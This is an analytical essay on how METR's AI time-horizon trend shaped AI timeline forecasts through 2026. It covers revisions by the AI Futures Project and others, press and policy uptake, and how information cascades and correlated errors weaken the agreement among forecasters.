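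- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- AI's speedup of software research was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began.

Respondents to a separate survey of predictions for 2025 made similar errors. They expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Benchmark scores and commercial use can evidently diverge a good deal within a year.

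Whether the time-horizon forecast held up depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's published curve, which contained an error. The published curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 appeared with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter under tdo's post called it strong evidence against the superexponential model. The commenter was right that the published curve would fail, but the corrected curve matched the data well, so the result was not good evidence against superexponential growth.

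In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the overall pace to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Part of this rise may come from changes in grading. The group had dropped its older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified was one of the worst misses. It had also begun to grade public and internal research speedups separately.

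The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. Both dates assume that the pace so far will carry over to a period when, in the scenario, AI does more and more of the research. Most of the scenario's dramatic events fall in 2027, so the group has graded only its least unusual part. The group also graded its own work, although it published the individual estimates in a spreadsheet.

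Some non-numerical predictions did worse. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hacking groups and insiders, but the group doubted that this was true of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Moving dates for the Automated Coder

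In December 2025 the new AI Futures Project model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Over the next eight months, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for the AC about two years earlier:

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
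| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Most of the change in April came from METR's horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to TH1.1, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need. Outside the benchmarks, they cited the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. They also gave a little weight to repeated predictions by researchers at AI companies that automated research was close.

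By August the horizon was only one of the forecast's three starting points, along with coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo moved the model's median one month earlier because of the AI 2027 grading. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when he forecast 2030 for the slightly harder superhuman coder milestone, and he thought it had served him well.

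The stated uncertainty was much larger than any of these revisions. Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC as January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. With such wide ranges, a two-year change in the median does not mean the earlier forecast was wrong. Before August, the group had also not made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so the medians may not be strictly comparable.

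### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger change. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. For Lifland, this was at least two years earlier than his August date for the AC, an easier milestone.

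They inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They looked for the cause of the mismatch in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The speedup was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August they had judged AI's contribution to software research to be far behind it.

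They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
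| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of the four extrapolations uses METR's time horizon, but they share a weakness because much of their evidence comes from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3, and a speedup that low would remove much of the reason for the revision.

The February 2027 date needs particular caution because discarding the runs that don't match METR's estimate leaves only a small and unusual part of the original forecast. If the speedup had such a low probability in the model because the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may also be wrong about what happens next. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because growth is slower in the runs that match both.

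Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier in response to the companies' own statements.

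A forecast of a SAR in 2027 will be easier to check than the earlier medians, which came with ranges of several years or decades. If 2027 ends without a SAR, that will count against the forecast, unless companies or governments have slowed development. The forecast is conditional on no such slowdown, so its accuracy would then remain unknown.

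## How the trend spread among safety researchers

The forecasts by Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all draw on a measurement that METR first published on March 19, 2025. It appeared in a widely read scenario within weeks and came up on the floor of the US Senate within a year. Some people used it as the starting point for their timelines, while others treated it as one piece of evidence among several or as a quick illustration of how fast AI was improving.

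### The first reactions

Kwa and colleagues wrote on METR's site that if the trend held, agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under five years". Ben West (2025), one of the paper's authors, posted the summary the same day as *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, but his copy has "in under a decade". By the next afternoon, a forum user reported that the finding had 2.8 million views on X.

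Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group was about to publish AI 2027, called the result "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now" in a reply to METR's post on LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do tasks of any length as well as professionals can. Kokotajlo added that he and Eli Lifland had done some calculations the day before and got AGI in 2028 if each doubling of the task horizon took about 10% less time than the last.

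Thomas Kwa largely agreed with the reasoning but explained why the paper had left it out. Deciding whether growth would speed up by 10% or 20% per doubling would have relied heavily on prior beliefs, which the authors thought too speculative for an academic paper. They also felt that their two extrapolated dates for a one-month horizon, 2027 and 2029–2030, already covered most of the uncertainty.

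Other LessWrong readers argued about whether the trend line already included the help AI gave programmers. One had heard research engineers say they coded more than three times as fast with AI. Several others didn't believe it, and one of them put his own speedup at 1.5 to 2 times. This disagreement later became central to forecasts based on coding uplift.

The EA Forum discussion was more sceptical. titotal, who later criticised the AI 2027 timelines model, objected that a 50% success rate is far from reliable and put the 80% horizon at under a minute. West replied that this figure was an average over all the models tested. He estimated that the 80% horizon was about two doublings behind the 50% one, a delay of roughly a year. The paper found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% one, which implies a delay of 14 to 18 months if horizons double every seven months.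 David Mathers, another user, thought the delay mattered less than the risk that the trend would break down before agents became reliable at long tasks, which was more likely the longer it had to continue.

Mathers also asked whether a one-hour horizon on the chart meant that a model could do every one-hour task, most of them, or only a particular kind. He described the paper's explanation as "completely over my head" and eventually found the answer in the abstract. Many later readers had the same trouble but did not ask for an explanation.

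Some critics objected to how people were using the paper more than to the paper itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus accepted that METR had not claimed its result applied to tasks in general, but complained that people on social media had. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* warned that many people took the paper to predict AI that could automate much of the economy within five years. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why AI had automated so little real work if it could already do most hour-long tasks.

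### How forecasters and advisers used it

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, weeks after METR's paper. Its timelines model relied on METR's horizons in both of its methods, so readers who noticed the trend encountered it as an assumption behind the story. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the model with Lifland, also co-authored the paper by Kwa and colleagues. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the forecast reached millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States.

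80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, brought the trend to a different audience by interviewing METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, for a podcast episode called *The most important graph in AI right now*. The episode's summary described the trend as a horizon of about an hour at the time, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that.

The organisation's later use of the chart was more guarded. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on July 3, 2026, Rob Wiblin presented it as the second of seven pieces of evidence, after AI companies' revenue. He admitted that in past episodes he had pointed to the chart as a sign that AI would soon take over AI research. Now he warned that coding is only one part of that research and takes up a shrinking share of the companies' staff time. He said that if he could look at only one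 number, he would choose the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Individual forecasters relied on the trend more directly. Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated it in August 2025 and Ajeya Cotra did so in January 2026, each adjusting the growth rate by judgment. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested a median estimate of three years to AGI. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power.

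Cotra also used the trend to judge what would not happen soon. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and several other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Claude Opus 4.6's result, 10% seemed about right to her again. She still thought full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

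In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that METR's trend had flaws but was still "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting coding automation. This claim was narrower than Kokotajlo's comment a year earlier, which was about AGI, because coding automation doesn't include choosing research directions or doing work outside software. By then the trend was also only one input to a larger model, and four months later the group preferred coding uplift as a starting point.

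Other organisations used METR's results without basing a forecast on them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in a footnote. They mainly argue that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research, so companies should track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff.

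Epoch AI republishes the horizons in its collection of benchmark results. It misreads the 50% horizon in its introduction to *METR Time Horizons*, which describes a model's score as based on the longest task the model can complete.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox recommended the chart to policymakers who had time to follow only one indicator. Fox advised them to watch the slope more than the latest point, and calculated that AI would manage week-long tasks in 2028 if the trend continued.

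### When a new score became news

Changes to METR's method attracted less notice than record scores. On January 29, 2026, METR released TH1.1, which gave a shorter doubling time. That change matters more to a forecast than any single model's score, but the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* suggested that excitement about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had overshadowed the release.

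The score for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later got much more attention. METR's Joel Becker recalled it as about 14.5 hours, though METR lowered its estimate to about 12 hours in a March correction. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from February 25, described a tech world that sometimes seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". It reported that the new result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

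METR's staff gave the public mixed signals. Becker told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there", because the range of possible values for Opus 4.6 was so wide. He also said that progress was accelerating and that he had stopped paying into a pension. Another METR researcher publicly posted a message he had written to old college friends, saying he was very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Anyone who heard both kinds of statement could easily conclude that what the measurement implied about the future was certain, even though the measurement itself was shaky.

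Coast FM explained that the chart uses a 50% success rate and that a few small changes to the tests could have altered the result. But it reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, which confuses task length with ability.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the Opus 4.6 score had done a lot to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up. The score was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the score to eight or 20 hours. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, that difference is almost six months of progress. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

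### Moore's law, the Keeling curve and the Senate

In a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted in April 2026 as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Kevin Roose compared the chart to famous exponential curves such as Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder that the number of components on a computer chip keeps doubling. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's task horizons, and that it was "only a slight exaggeration" to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. Companies and investors had many other reasons to spend money on AI, including revenue, so the article is better evidence of the chart's fame than of its financial effect.

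Roose asked METR's researchers to estimate the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to about 10%, so even the people who make the chart evidently disagreed.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026) compared measurements of AI to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that scientists have kept at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. Steinhardt described global monitoring of temperature and carbon dioxide as the foundation of modern climate policy, and argued that AI needs similar measurements to guide strategy. His first example was METR's horizons, because agents that can work unsupervised on week-long tasks pose different problems from agents limited to minutes of work. His second was Epoch AI's data on the growth of training compute.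 He acknowledged that choosing what to measure was easier in the case of carbon dioxide, since scientists understood how emissions lead to warming.

Comparing METR's chart to the Keeling curve or Moore's law makes it look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and Fithian point out that those two track physical quantities, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that analysts can criticise and improve. Moore's law also held for more than 50 years, according to Roose. METR's data covered only seven years when he wrote, and the doubling time had already changed.

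Senator Bernie Sanders cited METR in a speech on February 25, 2026, the same day as the Sky News report. According to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate that "the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 7 months". He didn't mention that the trend is for software tasks, that it uses a 50% success rate, or that task length is measured by how long humans take. The figure appears in one sentence of a long speech, mostly about jobs, billionaires, teenagers, electricity and the danger of losing control of AI. He ended by calling for a ban on new AI data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". A month later, his office announced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to impose such a moratorium.

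Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped catalyse calls for a slowdown, including calls by Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sanders's speech supports the more modest claim that he used the trend to illustrate the speed of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't quote Bengio, but he chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for that report.

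Sanders, Steinhardt and Sky News all gave the seven-month doubling time. It was still a fair description of the whole period since 2019, but METR had published the faster recent rate in January, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo soon adopted a doubling time of about four months. Over two years, the seven-month doubling time that the public was hearing multiplies the horizon by 11, while the four-month one that specialists were using multiplies it by 64.

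### METR's corrections

METR had been trying to correct misreadings since before the Opus 4.6 result. In a METR note dated January 22, 2026, Kwa wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support, though he still believed in the core results. Kwa and colleagues had already narrowed the paper's title, changing "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks" in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

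Other METR staff gave journalists the same message. Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson reported her comment, then set out his own list of myths about the graph. According to The Star, the MIT Technology Review article called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". On social media, David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 score, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

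METR was also open about its own errors. It corrected a fitting mistake that had made recent horizon estimates too long, and less than three weeks later it described the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

These efforts seem to have influenced specialists more than the press. Wiblin's four cautions in July closely follow points METR had made. But Roose, who had spent an afternoon at METR's office and mentioned that people misunderstood the chart, still described it as showing the length of task an agent could complete "reliably". He also introduced it as an answer to how long agents could work before getting stuck, the confusion Kwa's January note had addressed first.

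### How many researchers rely on it

The evidence that safety researchers widely rely on the trend comes from documents by prominent people and from observers' impressions. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, told the Times that METR's horizons had been "hugely influential" and had spread well beyond the Silicon Valley AI community. This evidence doesn't show what share of researchers use the trend or how much weight they put on it. The 2023 survey of AI authors doesn't show this either, because it came before METR's paper. View counts on X measure attention, and people who share a chart may not change their forecasts because of it.

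The documents also come from a small, overlapping group. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote several of them, Jurkovic worked on both the measurement and the AI 2027 forecast, and Cotra had joined METR by the time she revised her predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that many other researchers have longer timelines.

Citation counts would overstate how many people depend on the trend. Chan and colleagues mention METR in a footnote, but none of their recommendations depend on it. The AI Futures Project, however, relied on METR's data for most of its stated reasons for moving its forecast dates in its April 2026 update.

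## Why one trend line came to carry so much weight

In early 2025 forecasters had good reasons to prefer METR's trend to the alternatives. It used a familiar unit and covered a wide range of ability, and outsiders could check the analysis. These merits largely explain why specialists adopted it, but not why so few other measurements competed with it or how much forecasters rely on one another.

### The merits of the measurement

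A forecaster needs a threshold as well as a trend, and a threshold is easier to choose in a unit that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian regard the link to human time as the chart's key idea, and point to a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework for reading. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, but its points don't correspond to anything outside the tests. People can argue directly about whether an agent that completes month-long tasks could replace a coding team, whereas someone would first have to relate an ECI score to something else, as the AI Futures Project did with company revenue.

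The familiar unit is also easy to misread. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to an agent. The agent might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range to show a long trend. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and scores then levelled off around 90% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU could therefore separate the leading models for only about three years. METR's tasks covered everything from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-5's three hours or so, a factor of 5,400. This range was an advantage in 2025, but by May 2026 the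 best models had outgrown METR's tasks too, so it is a better explanation for why forecasters adopted the trend than for why they kept using it that summer.

METR also published enough data for outsiders to redo its analysis. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their new curves without special access, and other analysts have tested the estimates of how long tasks take humans and the shape of the trend. Several found faults, but the long-run growth still held, which is a good reason to trust it more. Outsiders can't test the tasks as easily, since METR keeps most of them private.

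The trend had no record of successful predictions at first, so such a record can't explain the early enthusiasm. Daniel Kokotajlo endorsed the result before anyone could have checked a prediction. The later record is a better reason to keep using the trend, though that record is mixed. Horizons kept growing exponentially, but much faster than the predicted seven-month doubling time.

### The people around the chart

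METR had a reputation for independence. Nguyen and Fithian quote a New York Times description of it as "the world's informal A.I. umpire". It also has close ties to the forecasters who use its work. Nikola Jurkovic, Ajeya Cotra and Kwa have each worked with METR and published their own forecasts. In her November post, Cotra thanked Ryan Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments.

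These ties have benefits. Forecasters can ask METR what a number means, and METR's staff answer critics in public. But people who comment on each other's drafts tend to hear the same arguments and overlook the same problems.

Trust in METR can't be the whole explanation, because METR's less striking results didn't spread as far. The release of TH1.1, for example, got little notice. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin pointed to another neglected result, this one from the 2025 paper, that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks. He thought this should have been the headline, and that the paper would then have had less impact. He is probably right about the impact. However, success rates rose at about the same pace on messy and tidy tasks, and forecasters would still have wanted a horizon because a success rate alone doesn't give a date.

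People can also copy a chart without the text that qualifies it. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argued that metrics lose precision as they become popular. Kwa's note would surprise many people who have seen only the chart. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also noted that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, and Kwa still didn't know why there was no correlation.

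The loss of such caveats helps explain why the public took the chart to cover more than software, but not why specialists used the trend despite having read them.

A rival measurement would be expensive. According to Lee, METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. At $50 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind TH1 would have cost about $126,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or running the models. Kwa wrote that METR itself did the minimum work needed for a sound result because building and timing tasks was so expensive.

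Fitting a new curve to METR's data takes very little work compared with collecting new data, so outsiders have produced many reanalyses and few new measurements. If several analysts confirm the trend using the same tasks and human completion times, they show that it doesn't depend on the choice of curve, but not that it would hold for different tasks.

### Information cascades

Forecasters may also rely on the trend partly because other forecasters do. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes how this can go wrong even when everyone behaves sensibly. In one example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone arrives, everybody gives A a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A.

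The next person has a tip for B but can infer that the person ahead had one for A. The two tips cancel out, which leaves the 51% starting estimate for A, so this person chooses A as well. Later arrivals learn nothing from that choice, because it would have been the same with either tip. They are all in the same position, so all 100 people end up in A, even though their combined information makes it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have learned of it and chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm done by ignoring one's own information a herd externality.

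Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often copying others leads to the wrong choice. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p* and can see what earlier people did, but not why. Anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. Once the first two people make the same choice, an informational cascade begins, in which everyone else copies them regardless of their own signals.

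The first two both choose correctly if both signals are right, which has probability *p*², or if only the first is right and the second person's coin toss favours copying, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2. These add up to *p*(*p* + 1)/2. If the two people choose differently, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), the next person is back where the first one started. The probability that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore

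*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

When people can see the choices made before theirs and each person's own signal is right 75% of the time, the whole population settles on the wrong choice about 19% of the time. If 21 people with such signals voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

A cascade is also fragile because it reflects only a few people's information. One public signal can break it, even one slightly less informative than a private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that an average of ten public signals per 1,000 people would raise the chance of the correct outcome from 81% to 98%.

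AI forecasting resembles this model in some ways. Whether to start from METR's trend is close to a yes-or-no choice, and a newcomer can see that prominent forecasters have chosen to start from it. In the model, everyone follows the first person to decide if that person is even slightly better informed than the rest. METR published first and knew its own data best.

Some forecasters also openly defer to each other. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in coding uplift than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple uplift calculation, this made his date for the Automated Coder (AC) about six months later. Deferring to them may well have improved his forecast, but anyone who averages Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

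In other ways the comparison fails. Forecasters usually publish their reasoning, their inputs and sometimes their code. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that people eventually settle on the right choice when they can see each other's signals as well as their actions. A forecast can also be any date, which reveals more than a yes or no. The 1992 cascade paper notes that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. Banerjee's formal model does have a continuous range, but it rewards only those who find the exact answer, whereas a forecast that is off by a month is still useful. Forecasters who use METR's trend also disagree by years, while people in a cascade all do the same thing.

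Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast removes much of the risk of a cascade, but it doesn't add new evidence. People who see each other's signals reach the right answer only because each person adds independent information. Twenty forecasters who all start from METR's measurements add much less information than twenty who each have their own evidence.

### The cost of shared evidence

Averaging many forecasts usually helps, because people who are too early partly cancel out people who are too late. An error that they all share doesn't cancel. Suppose there are *n* forecasters, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides the total by *n*²:

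[*n* × *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same, so the typical error of the average can't fall below *s* × √*r*, however many people take part. The table gives this error in years if each forecaster is typically off by two years.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
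|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of 20 forecasts is off by about 1.6 years, compared with 0.45 if the errors were independent. That makes it less accurate than the average of two independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but an error in METR's trend could easily produce a shared error of this size. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 8.6 doublings short of one work-year. If training on similar tasks made horizons appear to double every 4.6 months when the true figure was 6.2, everyone who extrapolated the trend to a work-year would predict it about 14 months too early.

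The forecasters' agreement would hide this. With a correlation of 0.6, their dates would typically differ from the group's average by about 1.3 years. A reader who assumed the errors were independent would divide 1.3 by the square root of 20 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about 0.3 years, but the true figure is more than five times as large.

Adding a forecast based on different evidence improves a combined forecast much more than adding another based on the trend. Going from 20 trend-based forecasters to 100 reduces the combined error from 1.57 years to 1.55. Adding one independent forecaster to the original 20, no more accurate than the others, reduces it to 1.24 if that forecast gets 38% of the weight. In a plain average of the 21, it gets less than 5% and the error is still 1.50. Even an independent forecaster who is typically off by four years would help more than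 the 80 extra trend-based forecasters, if weighted properly.

### Evidence against dominance

The correlation must be well below 1, because METR's trend determines only part of a forecast. In August 2026 the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project had the same horizon data and model, but their median dates for the AC were more than two years apart. Brendan Halstead's 80% range ran from January 2027 to January 2050. The forecasts differed because the forecasters made different judgments about thresholds, future growth and possible errors in the model.

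The group's other two starting points, coding uplift and revenue, gave dates similar to those from the time horizon. This is some evidence that the dates don't depend on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on METR itself. Kokotajlo took the lower bound of his estimate of current uplift from METR's trial with software developers, though he also drew on a survey by Anthropic and a private estimate by Greenblatt.

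Many people start from other measures of AI progress. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures, including METR's horizon. Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. These alternatives don't rely on METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans, but training for automatically scored tests could inflate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as well as METR's horizons.

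Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" uses more distinct evidence. It compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and argues that its effects will take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Nguyen and Fithian present the essay as a stark contrast to AI 2027. The two disagree, but they are partly about different questions. AI could automate most research at a few companies while hospitals and law firms were still deciding how to use it, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't by itself refute an early date for automated research. It is a better objection to treating that date as the date when AI transforms the economy.

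Overall, the trend has clearly dominated one community's forecasts of coding automation, but not thinking about AI's future in general.

### A new measure from the same source

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons, but its next major revision still followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. Scripps News reported the main finding, a doubling of the company's pace, the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She noted that it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had, including the AI 2027 team.

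Four days after Cotra's post, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They wrote that many factors had influenced them but "the single biggest source was the METR report".

This evidence is different from a time horizon, and a mistake in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans wouldn't affect it. But the forecasts still depend on METR's judgment, and they now also depend on what one company chose to show METR and allowed it to publish. According to Lorica, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

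Anyone can refit METR's time horizons from its open data, which largely solved the problem in the economists' model, where people observe a conclusion but not the information behind it. The redactions also bring that problem back, because readers can't see why METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If ten forecasters adopt that figure, they are all repeating one judgment.

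A statement from Anthropic offers some support. Cotra reports that the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. This statement doesn't depend on METR's judgment, but both come from inside the same company.

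Relying on one source can be reasonable, since no other outside group had comparable access and a detailed investigation can be worth more than many extrapolations. Still, accepting the speedup that METR's estimates implied requires great confidence in them. In August, the chance of a speedup that large was less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model. By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 4% to 50% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Anyone who thinks METR's evidence is weaker than that should either remain doubtful about the speedup or conclude, as Lifland and colleagues did, that the old model was unreliable.

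### Checks for a reader of these forecasts

When several forecasts agree, readers should first check where their inputs came from. Author names and method titles are poor guides to this. The coding-uplift forecast sounds independent of METR but uses METR's trial with developers, and several differently named methods in the November 2026 forecasts rely on figures from Anthropic. It also helps to check whose opinions a forecaster has already taken into account, since two forecasts can reflect a single opinion if one forecaster deferred to the other.

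The next step is to remove the shared evidence and see what is left. A forecast that simply extends METR's line to a one-month horizon has nothing left. Without the time horizon, the AI Futures Project's August forecast can still use coding uplift, which gives a date around May 2028 with Kokotajlo's inputs, so it hardly depends on the horizon. Removing METR's assessment from the November forecast still leaves an extrapolation of Anthropic's own figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation, which gives late 2027. Removing everything that comes from Anthropic would take away much more of the case for 2027, so dependence on that company is the greatest concern.

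Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, which matters because a single new measurement is rarely decisive. Suppose the longest horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. By June 2027, it would be about 160 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 80 hours if it doubled every seven months. METR's measurements have often been uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a result of 110 hours would fit both rates, and people could cite it for whichever they already believed. The two projections won't differ by a factor of four until early 2028.

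A forecaster could therefore commit now to adopting a longer doubling time if the horizon is still below 150 hours at the start of 2028, and to ignoring smaller surprises before then. It would be better to also predict a result from outside METR and Anthropic, such as how often open-source maintainers will accept AI-written code without changes by a given date. If the horizon kept rising while that rate stayed flat, the forecaster would have to explain the difference instead of extending the trend line.
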